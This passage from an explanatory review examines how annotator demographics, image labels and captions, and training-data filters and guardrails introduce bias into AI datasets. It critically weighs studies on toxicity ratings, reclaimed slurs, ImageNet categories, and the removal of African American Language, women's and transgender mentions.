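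Groups also differ over content that isn't about them. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), a sample of 262 people, matched to the US population by sex, age and race, rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5. Black participants rated the same comments 0.29 points higher than White participants on average, and people in their early sixties rated them 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Men and women did not differ significantly. When another 506 people rated the politeness of work emails, Black participants gave higher scores than White participants, so they were not simply harsher judges. Participants with a college degree found the emails less polite than those who had only finished high school did.

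These gaps are small on a five-point scale, but they don't seem to be specific to one dataset. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) examined several collections of toxicity and hate-speech labels and found that annotators' ethnicity and gender consistently helped explain polarised ratings.

Pei and Jurgens also compared the ratings they collected with the Reddit comments' existing scores. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants and only about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants, and they infer that White annotators probably produced most of the original scores. Sample size may explain part of the gap. Each comment had about nine raters, and in a group that mirrors the US population, only about one of them would be Black and five or six would be White. One person's rating is much noisier than an average of five or six, and noise lowers the correlation.

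### Lived experience as expertise

The best argument for preferring in-group annotators is that they know more. Denton and colleagues compare lived experience with the training of a doctor who labels medical scans. Women, for example, face more sexual harassment online than men, and women who have experienced online abuse are more likely than men to recognise it as abuse. In terms of Coyne's three roles, this makes them a source of evidence about something the designers may not know.

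But demographics don't always determine who has such knowledge. Denton and colleagues cite one study in which labels from feminist and antiracist activists improved a hate-speech model, and another on images tweeted by young people involved with gangs in Chicago. Interpreting the images took knowledge of local slang and gang activity, which another young person of the same race from the same city might not have. A developer who recruits annotators by race or gender is using these categories as a proxy for experience, and even annotators from the right group may lack the experience needed.

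### When members disagree

Reclaimed slurs, which some members of the targeted group now use with pride or affection, are a hard test of the idea that members are the best judges of content about their group. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay people) and the b-word (against women). Members of the relevant communities judged whether each use was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and what kind of reclamation it might be. They also said whether a moderation system should report the post, first assuming that its author belonged to the group and then assuming that the author did not.

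The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Expected disagreement is how often annotators would disagree if their labels were shuffled at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Researchers usually consider 0.80 high. Chance and colleagues report 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word, which appear to be averages over the seven questions they asked. Members agreed most about whether a use was derogatory, but alpha for that question was still only 0.19 to 0.33.

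Alpha can also be low when people mostly agree. Suppose two annotators judge 100 posts and agree on 90. If "report" and "don't report" are equally common, alpha is 0.80. If both say "report" for 90 posts and they split on the other ten, alpha is −0.05, because shuffled labels would match just as often. This could explain why alpha was −0.06 on whether to report outsiders who use the n-word, since members may have wanted to report nearly all of them. It does not explain the answers about reclamation, because all of a slur's annotators chose the same type for only 3 to 7% of posts. When they did, they nearly always agreed that the slur was not reclaimed.

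Only 21 people completed the study's annotation, with between six and nine for each slur. The researchers found them through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. They received no training, and some had grown up outside the United States, where the same words can have different histories. Missing context also caused disagreement. One reader took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. The alphas show that a handful of members can't be expected to give the same answer, but given these limits they are not a reliable estimate of how much disagreement there is within these communities.

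It isn't always clear who counts as a member, either. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they considered themselves an outsider to it and saw it as belonging to gay men who are not trans. A dataset with a single "LGBTQ+" category would list this person as an in-group annotator for the slur.

Annotators' judgements can reveal a fault in a tool even when the annotators disagree with each other. Chance and colleagues compared the share of annotators who would report each post with the score that Perspective gave it. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when annotators assumed the author was Black and 0.14 when they assumed otherwise. Perspective scores only the text and in effect treats every author as an outsider, which is likely to penalise Black users who use the word among themselves. The author's assumed identity made much less difference to the gap for the f-word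 (0.31 and 0.30) and the b-word (0.18 and 0.22).

Asking a member can itself become stereotyping. Suppose that 60% of gay people would report a certain post, compared with 40% of everyone else. Two gay annotators picked at random would disagree about it 48% of the time. A developer who hires one of them and records the answer as what gay people think assumes that they all think alike, and the annotator being gay doesn't justify that assumption. *Beyond Consensus* warns about the same mistake, the ecological fallacy, in which people infer an individual's view from a group average. A panel of a few hundred people would still show the difference between 60% and 40%, provided that the developer keeps the percentages.

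### Asking annotators what shaped their judgement

In *reflexive annotating*, annotators say which parts of their identity influenced their judgements, so researchers don't have to decide in advance which parts matter. In *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), 30 crowd workers first named their ethnicity, gender and any disability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two short advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. Finally, they highlighted passages they found fair or unfair, tagged each with the parts of their identity that had influenced them, and explained why.

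The relevant part of a person's identity changed from one text to the next. One Black woman cited her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty product. People also reacted in opposite ways to the same words. The product's promise of "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made one woman feel good because she disliked her skin, but another took it to mean that she was not pretty enough. Some workers reconsidered their answers. One had rated the job advertisement "very fair" but then noticed that requiring native English speakers would exclude bilingual people who speak the language perfectly.

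But a worker's own account isn't always accurate. The same woman objected that the beauty advertisement would make people on low incomes feel excluded, but tagged the objection with her gender rather than her class. Others wrote only a word or two, which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice not to invest more effort. Some of them may instead have misunderstood the task.

The method is also slow. Workers took 32 minutes on average for two texts, including the introduction, whereas the median participant in Pei and Jurgens's study rated 50 comments in 13 minutes, so each text took about sixty times as long. The method can also upset workers. In follow-up interviews with five of them, one described painful childhood memories, and another felt guilty about the advantages of being white. Detailed answers about identity could also be used to identify anonymous workers. Arzberger and colleagues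 suggest keeping the method for high-stakes or morally complicated cases.

Their study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how far reflection changes labels. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested a related method with 104 people and 30 posts about immigration, religion or gender. The posts looked harmless, but the researchers had designed them so that people with relevant experience would probably read them differently. Half of the participants had such experience according to their recruitment profiles; for the posts about immigration, for example, these were migrants. Before labelling, 60 participants read a short story about a related dispute and discussed their own lives with a chatbot. The chatbot turned the conversation into a first-person account that they could consult while labelling.

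Recruiting people for their experience made no significant difference to how harmful they found the posts. Prompting people to recall their experience raised the average rating from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale, and the share of "clearly harmful" labels from 9.5% to 17.3%. It also lowered agreement between raters (alpha) from 0.11 to 0.07. For posts about gender, the average rating hardly changed, but the ratings varied more. Prompting had a larger effect on people who had not been recruited for relevant experience. Many of them drew on something the recruitment questions had not covered. When judging posts about gender, for instance, some referred to their social class or the region where they grew up.

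Participants may also have given harsher ratings because they sensed that the researchers wanted them to. Munir and colleagues reply that such a hint would have made the answers more alike, but it could equally have made them more varied if some people took the hint and others ignored it. The result on recruitment is also tentative, because each group had only 52 people and the categories were fairly crude. Seven of the 52 people in the group without relevant experience later said that they did have some.

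The preparation added about 11 minutes per person. Munir and colleagues suggest that annotation platforms could reuse each worker's account for later tasks, which would make the added time per label very small. But a language model writes that account after a conversation of about five replies, so annotators who rely on it may be judging posts by the model's version of their experience.

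## How do labels and captions turn pictures of people into stereotypes?

A model learns to connect photographs with language from labels and captions, which may come from annotators, from the people who posted the pictures or, increasingly, from other models. Writing a label or caption means deciding what kind of person the picture shows and which details to mention. The first decision often involves guessing gender, ethnicity, occupation or income from a face and some clothes.

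Either decision can produce a stereotype. The caption "traditional housewife" misidentified the engineer. Another annotator might write "smiling woman in a headscarf" under her picture and "senior engineer" under a male colleague's. Both captions could be accurate, but a model that sees thousands of such pairs will learn to associate engineers with men.

### Guessing from a face

In *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* (2023), Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues asked 98 people from 21 countries to guess strangers' incomes. The participants included equal numbers of men and women, and 14 people from each of seven ethnic categories. Each participant saw 14 portraits, all with neutral expressions and plain backgrounds, and rated each person's income on a slider from low to high. They also rated how warm, competent, competitive and high-status the person seemed.

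Guesses about income rose with perceived status (a correlation of 0.77) and competence (0.54), but were almost unrelated to perceived warmth. The correlation with status is unsurprising, since status and income are nearly the same idea. The same people guessed income and rated competence, so some may have inferred competence from the income they had guessed. The guesses also differed considerably with the ethnicity of the person in the portrait, which is better evidence of stereotyping. The person's sex made no significant difference. The researchers deliberately did not report which ethnic groups received the higher guesses.

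Participants' own ethnicity had no significant overall effect on their income guesses, but it affected how they rated some groups relative to others. Recruiting a mixed panel can therefore average out differences between annotators, but it leaves any stereotype they share.

The study used only eight portraits per ethnic category and had no record of what the people in them earned, so it can't show how wrong the guesses were. But even a belief that is true on average can produce badly distorted labels. Suppose that 60% of group A and 40% of group B earn more than the national median. An annotator who knows this and has no other relevant information will be right most often by labelling everyone in A "high income" and everyone in B "low income". These labels are right 60% of the time, but the dataset shows a gap of 100 percentage points instead of 20. If every annotator reasons this way, they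 will agree perfectly, so checking their agreement won't reveal the problem.

Annotators in different countries can disagree even about skin tone, which they can see in the picture. For *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues photographed 19 people in varied light and asked annotators to match each picture to one of the ten shades on the Monk Skin Tone scale. Five annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana judged each picture. Annotators within each country were very consistent, scoring between 0.86 and 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect, but the countries differed systematically. In a smaller test with professional photographers, those in India mostly placed one person between shades 3 and 5, while those in the United States chose shades 5 to 7.

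A developer who hires annotators in a single country could therefore see excellent agreement and never learn that annotators elsewhere would have chosen different shades. Pooling labels across countries worked fairly well. For 18 of the 19 people, the median label was within one shade of the label approved by Ellis Monk, who designed the scale. This test is lenient because it accepts up to three of the ten shades. Schumann and colleagues recommend ten annotators for difficult pictures, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

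The purpose of a label matters for pictures too. In a pilot, dermatologists tried to judge the skin underneath people's clothing, as they might in a medical examination. The researchers wanted to know how people look to others, so they used photographers instead.

### ImageNet's categories for people

ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures, made possible much of the progress in image recognition after 2009. Its creators took its 21,841 categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into a hierarchy. They searched the web for pictures matching each noun and asked Mechanical Turk workers to click on those that showed it. Of the categories, 2,832 were kinds of people.

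A decade later, a team that included some of the original creators reviewed those categories. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that twelve graduate students judged 1,593 of them unsafe. These categories contained about 600,000 pictures. Some were slurs or profanities, which the creators had tried to exclude in 2009, but they had removed only the words that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive. Others, such as "orphan", "separatist" and "Zen Buddhist", were "sensitive", meaning that the word is harmless in itself but could offend when applied to a stranger's photograph. The students were told to include words that they would not like someone to apply to them. They were proxies too, since nobody took part as an orphan or a Buddhist, but they were also told to flag anything doubtful, so their mistakes probably led to too many removals rather than too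 few.

The team then asked online workers to rate how easily each of the remaining 1,239 words brings an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Only 158 scored 4 or more. The words that scored lower included "vegetarian", "policyholder", "epidemiologist" and "great-niece", which no one can reliably recognise in a photograph.

Yang and colleagues explain how these categories nevertheless acquired pictures. A search engine returns the most distinctive images for a word, so a search for "Bahamian" tends to find people in traditional costume rather than the many Bahamians in ordinary clothes. A worker then sees the person in costume and is asked whether this is a Bahamian, and people tend to answer "yes" to such questions. ImageNet required more agreement for words that were hard to recognise, but there were so many candidate pictures that some usually passed. A model trained on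 the result learns to associate Bahamians with traditional costume. This can happen even if no worker is prejudiced and nearly every label is true.

High accuracy doesn't show that a category makes sense. The team trained an image classifier on 143 of the categories, and the classifier recognised "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) 89% of the time. Many of the pictures for that category showed old artefacts, which are easy to tell apart from photographs of people. Overall, though, the classifier did better on words that people found easy to picture (64%) than on the others (53%).

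The ratings are also flawed. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because raters thought of a daughter they knew, although nothing visible distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. "Mother" also passed, but its pictures mostly show women holding children, even though a woman can be a mother without a child in the picture.

Yang and colleagues announced that they would remove the 1,593 unsafe categories and advised researchers not to train on the 1,081 that were hard to picture. That left fewer than 6% of the original categories of people. The change had little effect on most research, which uses a set of 1,000 ImageNet categories from an annual competition. Only three of those are kinds of people (scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players), and none of the three was judged unsafe or hard to picture.

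The team also had workers label the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 13,900 of the remaining pictures. On average, 6% of a category's pictures showed someone with dark skin, but the figure was 66% for "rapper". It was 52% for "first lady", because most of those pictures were of Michelle Obama. Yang and colleagues decided against publishing the labels, since a wrong guess about gender or age could distress the person in the photograph. They planned to offer a tool that balances a category by leaving out some pictures of the larger groups. Withholding the labels gives the people in the pictures some protection, but other researchers can't use them to check whether a model makes more mistakes about one group than another.

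### What people choose to mention

A written description gives annotators more freedom than a fixed category. Social psychologists have found that people tend to describe the character of someone who fits their expectations, as in "he is professional and clean-cut". When someone surprises them, they rely more on visible details, such as "he served a drink". Readers take the first kind of description as a lasting fact about the person and the second as a passing one.

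Otterbacher (2018), in *Social Cues, Social Biases*, tested whether annotators do the same. The 12 stock photographs showed a white man, a white woman, a Black man and a Black woman in each of three jobs: bartender, firefighter and police officer. All were smiling and in uniform. White American workers on Mechanical Turk wrote 1,260 descriptions. Some saw only the photograph, while others also saw three "popular tags" that Otterbacher had made up and used for every picture: "smile", "strong" and "clever".

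Without the tags, workers used more subjective words for white bartenders than for Black ones. There was no such difference for the other two jobs, and none between men and women. With the tags, the difference between white and Black bartenders remained, and workers also used more subjective words for men than for women among both bartenders and firefighters. In these two jobs, they mentioned the character or mood of women and of Black people less often. White male workers used more subjective words for white men than for everyone else, but white female workers did not do the same for white women.

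Workers who had just read "strong" and "clever" unsurprisingly wrote more about character, but the increase was larger for some of the people pictured than for others, although the tags were identical. Otterbacher's explanation is that the tags hinted at what the descriptions were for, which gave workers' expectations more influence over their wording.

This explanation fits the results only partly. Most American bartenders are women, so Otterbacher predicted no difference between male and female bartenders, but workers who saw the tags used subjective words at different rates for the two. The experiment also used only one photograph for each combination of job, race and gender. Among the tagged pictures of bartenders, the Black woman's received fewer subjective words than the other three, so something particular to that picture might explain much of the differences by race and gender. The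 effects were also small, as race or gender explained at most 6% of the variation in subjective words.

Even so, the experiment suggests a risk in the common practice of showing annotators earlier tags to encourage better answers. A few early descriptions could influence all the later ones, and adding more annotators wouldn't correct this if they had all seen the same tags.

### Captions written by models

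Developers now often have a model write the captions. In *TextTeacher*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) used captioning models to describe the pictures in ImageNet, which has category labels but no captions. The extra text raised the accuracy of image classifiers by up to 2.7 percentage points. Machine-written captions are cheap, and they can mention far more of a picture than a hurried annotator or website author would.

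The extra detail has a drawback. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared three sets of machine-enriched captions with short human ones for the same pictures from COCO, a widely used dataset. For one picture, the human caption mentions a girl at a table with sandwiches and milk. The longest machine caption places her in a "cozy kitchen", adds a man on a couch in the background and suggests a family meal.

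| Captions | Average length in tokens | Wrong gender | Mention an absent object | Stereotyping score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (COCO) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 1.2 |
| FuseCap | 40 | 3.2% | 9.2% | 14.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 2.5% | 20.7% | 17.4 |

The stereotyping score depends on how well a program can learn to tell from the captions whether a picture shows a man or a woman. Hirota and colleagues compare its accuracy with that of a program trained on the human captions, so the human captions score 0 by definition. The score is an imperfect measure of stereotyping because a caption of 166 tokens contains many more clues than one of 11, and the score can't separate accurate clues, such as a dress the woman really is wearing, from invented ones. It does show that the longer captions tie gender more closely to everything else in the picture, and a model can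 then learn those associations.

The researchers also trained the same captioning model on each set. Training on machine-written captions made gender errors only slightly more common, at 3.4% to 4.8% of the model's own captions, compared with 3.1% after training on human captions. The difference in stereotyping scores was larger, at 5.5 for human captions and up to 17.3 for machine-written ones.

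Newer models rarely get the gender wrong when they write a caption. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested six of them on two sets of pictures. For every model, the error rates for men and women were within two percentage points of each other. However, the test also counted captions that used "person" as correct. In another test, the models had to continue a phrase about someone in a picture, such as "the doctor and", with either "his" or "her". MiniCPM, which had shown almost no gap in its captions, had an error rate 27.5 points higher for women than for men. Equal error rates in captions may therefore mean only that a model can avoid stating a gender.

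Developers often show a model a few sample captions to copy. Xiang and colleagues found that when all the samples showed men, most of the models made more mistakes about women, and vice versa. The effect on captions was small. With eight samples, one model's error rate for women was 2.3% after samples of men and 0.8% after samples of women. The standard scores for caption quality barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem.

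There is less evidence about race. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a model to describe individual people in a collection of about 400 million web pictures. They chose the captioning model by using GPT-5.1 to judge which of two captions was more correct, detailed and fluent. The captions contained few words related to crime and were positive in tone overall. This suggests little open hostility, but positive captions can still stereotype people.

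The same study offers the best evidence that a dataset's text affects the models trained on it, though the text it examined was the websites' original alt text. Girrbach and colleagues used software to label the apparent gender of people in the pictures, then counted how often men and women appeared alongside various categories of words. A simple formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on the collection: CLIP, which matches pictures to text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures. This result is a correlation and covers only gender.

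An image generator can become biased without biased captions. *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2025) describes an experiment in which Stable Diffusion generated pictures from 1,000 human-written captions and was then trained on those pictures, for ten rounds. The colours became more saturated. Across ten occupations, the model also drew a growing share of women, including in occupations where it already drew mostly women. The captions contained no gendered words and never changed, so they can't have caused the shift. When the researchers reduced the saturation after each round, the proportions for most occupations moved back towards their starting values.

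Hu and colleagues conclude that saturation drove the shift, perhaps because the model associates vivid colour with women. The intervention makes this conclusion fairly convincing, but a program judged the gender of the people in the pictures, and it may be more likely to classify people in colourful images as women. The experiment also tested only one small generator in an artificial loop.

Image generators stereotype people. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.3 million pictures that five generators made from prompts that did not mention gender. Women appeared mostly in caring roles and men in technical or physical work. But the study does not show how much of this comes from captions. A direct test would train two generators on identical pictures, one with human captions and one with machine captions,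 and compare the people they depict. Hirota and colleagues came closest to this, but they trained captioning models rather than image generators.

### Asking the people in the pictures

The labels in these studies mostly record how people look to others. When Girrbach and colleagues checked their ethnicity labels for LAION-400M on 648 pictures, two human annotators agreed only moderately (0.65 on a measure that, like alpha, corrects for chance), and the software agreed with them about as well (0.64). The software can therefore stand in for a human annotator, but the comparison doesn't measure how often either would agree with the person in the photograph. Humans often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, categories that the people pictured might well combine or reject. The gender software sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

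Researchers can measure that error with self-reported labels. If 1,000 people state their gender and annotators then guess it from photographs, a researcher can count the wrong guesses and see whether they are more common for some groups. Schumann and colleagues point to Casual Conversations, a dataset in which participants gave their own gender and age, but note that such datasets are expensive and tend to contain clean images unlike ordinary web pictures. The method also requires contact with the people pictured, which nobody has for the roughly 200 million figures that Girrbach and colleagues labelled.

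Schumann and colleagues argue that self-reported labels suit questions about how a system treats people of a given identity, while observers' labels suit questions about how it responds to appearance. If a camera fails on dark skin, the relevant label is how the skin looks in the picture, and people find it hard to judge even their own skin tone. Casual Conversations itself used outside annotators to label skin tone. Observers have much less evidence of a person's religion or ethnic identity, so the person's own answer is the obvious standard.

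Self-report can establish that a woman is Moroccan and an engineer, but not whether a caption should mention either. Dataset creators could ask her that too, by letting her write or correct her own description. This would take more effort than ticking a box, but it would record what she considers relevant.

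## Whose language and identities do training-data filters remove?

Filters can remove pictures and text from a dataset altogether, whereas a bad caption leaves a picture in with the wrong description. Filters replace the judgement of the people who wrote the material or appear in it, and those people rarely learn that a developer has discarded it.

### How filters work

The simplest filter is a *blocklist* of words. The developer deletes any document that contains one of them, whatever the context. Google researchers applied such a list to C4, a widely used corpus (collection of text) they built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) explains that the list was originally meant to keep "bad" words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Hiding a suggestion does little harm, since the user can still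 type the word, but the researchers used the same list to delete whole pages from C4.

A *toxicity classifier* learns from texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. It then scores new texts, and developers remove those that score above a threshold. The classifier for Dolma, an open corpus of about 2.5 billion documents, learnt from Jigsaw, a set of labelled online comments.

A *quality classifier* learns to distinguish a small collection of "good" text from ordinary web pages. Developers then keep the pages it scores highest, as Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues describe in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the good text included Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) cite research finding that this filter favoured text from wealthier, urban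 and larger schools.

Newer quality classifiers, such as FineWeb-Edu's, are trained to reproduce a language model's scores instead. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that these classifiers also favour certain subjects, such as science. The three they tested can process only 512 tokens at a time, so a long page may be kept or removed based on an excerpt.

A classifier can repeat an annotation mistake on a much larger scale. Suppose 50 of 10,000 labelled comments contain a harmless phrase from African American Language (AAL), and annotators without context mark 40 of the 50 as toxic. Those 40 labels are 0.4% of the dataset, so they hardly affect its overall accuracy. But if the phrase appears on one web page in 10,000, a corpus of 2.5 billion pages has 250,000 pages with the phrase, and a classifier trained on those labels may remove most of them. Random mistakes do less damage because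 the classifier doesn't learn a consistent rule from them.

### The C4 blocklist

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The list had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%), which held 21% of the tokens. The token share is higher because long documents have more chances to contain a listed word. Only about 31% of the removed documents were in groups with largely sexual content. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

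Documents that mention a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of the removed documents that mention "lesbian" or "gay" and found that 22% and 36%, respectively, were neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage or dating. Removing these was clearly a mistake, but most of the sampled documents were the kind of material the list was meant to catch.

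The researchers then used software to estimate each document's variety of English. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents classified as AAL and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English. The software learnt these categories from 60 million tweets and census data on race, so it may be unreliable on web pages. If it learnt to associate swear words with AAL, it would tend to classify documents containing blocklisted words as AAL, which would exaggerate the difference.

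### African American Language in 12 corpora

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same software to look for AAL in 12 open corpora. AAL made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in most of them, but only 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which has one of the strictest filters. The blocklist explains only part of this scarcity, since removing it would have raised AAL's share of C4 from 0.07% to only 0.11%.

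Deas and colleagues conclude that AAL is underrepresented compared with the US population. That is very likely true, but population is a rough benchmark because many AAL speakers write web pages in White Mainstream English (WME), the variety associated with white Americans and common in schools and newspapers.

The software identified AAL poorly. Three native speakers who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had selected. They found features of AAL in 45% of the texts it rated 50 to 60% likely to be AAL, but in only 23% of those it rated 90% or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of performers such as Lil Wayne. The true share of AAL may therefore be even lower than reported, unless the software also missed a lot of it. These errors also affect the 42% removal rate, because many of the documents used to calculate it were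 probably not AAL.

Much of the AAL that remained in C4 was unlike everyday speech. The annotators judged 51% of the texts with AAL features unlikely to be by a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to be written by a human. Others came from companies imitating AAL in their marketing, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below." Such judgements can be wrong, since annotators in an earlier study rated 21% of human-written AAL texts as unnatural or probably not human.

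Song lyrics were also common. About 12% of the AAL documents in C4 shared a sequence of eight tokens with a collection of hip hop lyrics. Some matches this short may be coincidences, but the researchers expect the true figure to be higher because their collection was incomplete and they could not match altered spellings. Hip hop is an important part of Black culture, but lyrics are a poor guide to how people would phrase everyday requests to a chatbot.

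The annotators also judged 24.5% of the AAL texts in C4 to reinforce stereotypes, and 28.9% to be inappropriate for a language model to produce. They had almost no agreement on which texts were stereotypical. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance as alpha does, was −0.02, compared with 0.62 on whether the writer was a native speaker. Deas and colleagues deliberately did not define "stereotype" in detail because they wanted personal views. Each pair of annotators had on average only about 14 texts in common for this question, so the kappa is very uncertain. The 24.5% is best read as the average impression of three people, not as the share of texts that AAL speakers in general would find stereotypical.

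By the same annotators' judgements, the blocklist partly worked as intended. Stereotypical and inappropriate texts were more common in the version of C4 without it.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 more recent filters, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality classifiers, on equal numbers of AAL and WME texts from the web. Thirteen gave AAL lower average scores, making removal more likely. Two of the three exceptions had been trained to recognise quality from Wikipedia, which is surprising because Wikipedia contains little AAL. The AAL texts were about a third shorter on average, which may have affected some scores. The study compared scores rather than removals, which depend on the threshold each developer sets.

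The scores also depended on the type of AAL. Eleven of the 16 filters rated transcripts of real conversations above both tweets and lyrics. But few such transcripts exist online, so a developer who wants more everyday AAL would have to find new sources as well as change the filter.

### Mentions of women

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) measured how seven filters affect mentions of named people. They took five samples of about 100,000 documents each from Common Crawl and looked up the people's gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The C4 blocklist, which they call the Shutterstock list, removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. The three toxicity classifiers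 removed less than 1% of mentions of any group, but generally more for women than for men.

Some of this difference comes from the filters removing the content they target. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women in the sentences that the word lists and toxicity classifiers flagged, but it was not among the five most common before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that such removals are not necessarily bad, although they reduce mentions of certain women.

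Quality classifiers had the opposite effect. One trained on pages linked on Reddit removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. It changed the balance far more than the blocklist did because it removed much more text. The published counts imply that women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the blocklist and 24.7% after this classifier. The study's conclusion that filtering worsens women's underrepresentation therefore applies to filters for harmful content, but not to filtering as a whole.

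The quality classifier did not remove much harmful text either. It kept 69% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences. The toxicity classifiers also disagreed with each other, and profanity-check, another popular tool, flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Developers who pick one classifier over another are therefore choosing between different ideas of harm, often without having seen the labels used to train either.

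### Transgender and Central American mentions

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) later tested four filters and three *guardrails*. A guardrail is a model that checks users' requests or another model's replies and can block them. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged, grouped by whom the sentences mention.

| System | Type | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
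|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Shutterstock | List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Dolma | Toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | Abuse classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guardrail (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | Guardrail | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | Guardrail (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

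All three guardrails flagged transgender mentions at least roughly one and a half times as often as cisgender ones. Of the four filters, only the Shutterstock list did so, while the other three flagged transgender mentions as often as cisgender ones or slightly less. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that all the systems over-flag marginalised groups. Its results for non-binary people are also mixed. Qwen3Guard flagged them more often than men, MD-Judge less often, and Llama Guard about as often.

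These percentages can't be the rates for ordinary web pages. In the samples that Stranisci and Hardmeier took from the same crawl, the Shutterstock list removed only 2 to 4% of mentions. According to the later paper, the rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. If so, the four filters' rates should add up to at least 100% for every group, but for cisgender people they add up to only 77%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

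If the sentences were selected in this way, the comparison doesn't show which group the filters flag more often overall. Suppose the filters flag 100 of 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 100 of 10,000 about cisgender people. If 77 of the first hundred contain a listed sexual word, but only 49 of the second, the table would show 77% and 49% even though both groups lose 1% of their sentences. Similarly, the guardrail results would only show how guardrails treat sentences that the filters had already flagged.

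The figures for Central Americans are even more extreme, and the paper does not describe what the sentences were about. They most likely came from pornographic websites, which often use nationalities as categories. Nearly all the sentences contained a sexual word, and two of the guardrails flagged nearly all of them, but the filters aimed at slurs and abuse flagged almost none. The paper does not give the number of sentences for the region, but a rate of 0.2% is possible only with at least 400, so the result is not a fluke from a few sentences. Hundreds of sentences could still come from a handful of websites, however. The result is therefore weak evidence that filters would remove a news report or a travel blog about Guatemala. It may instead show that pornography makes up much of the text that mentions Central Americans in this sample, which would be a representational harm in the source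 material.

### Would people keep what the filters remove?

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove the document each came from. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept praised two characters in a story, a "blonde baby dyke" and an African-American drag queen. Another, flagged by Dolma's classifier, explained how doctors examine a wart.

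These figures probably overstate how often filters are wrong, because the researchers included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 sentences. Other systems also flag 800 of them, and people would keep half of those 800 and 95% of the 200 disputed ones. People would then keep 59% of all the sentences the filter flagged, but about 90% of a sample with 450 disputed sentences and 50 undisputed ones.

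The students were proxies for the people in the sentences. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Their reasons also conflicted. One advertisement for webcam performers was marked for removal because it objectified sex workers, while an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad was marked for keeping because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The study didn't ask any sex workers what they would prefer. Stranisci and colleagues describe the exercise as a first-pass audit and want a more diverse group of annotators in future.

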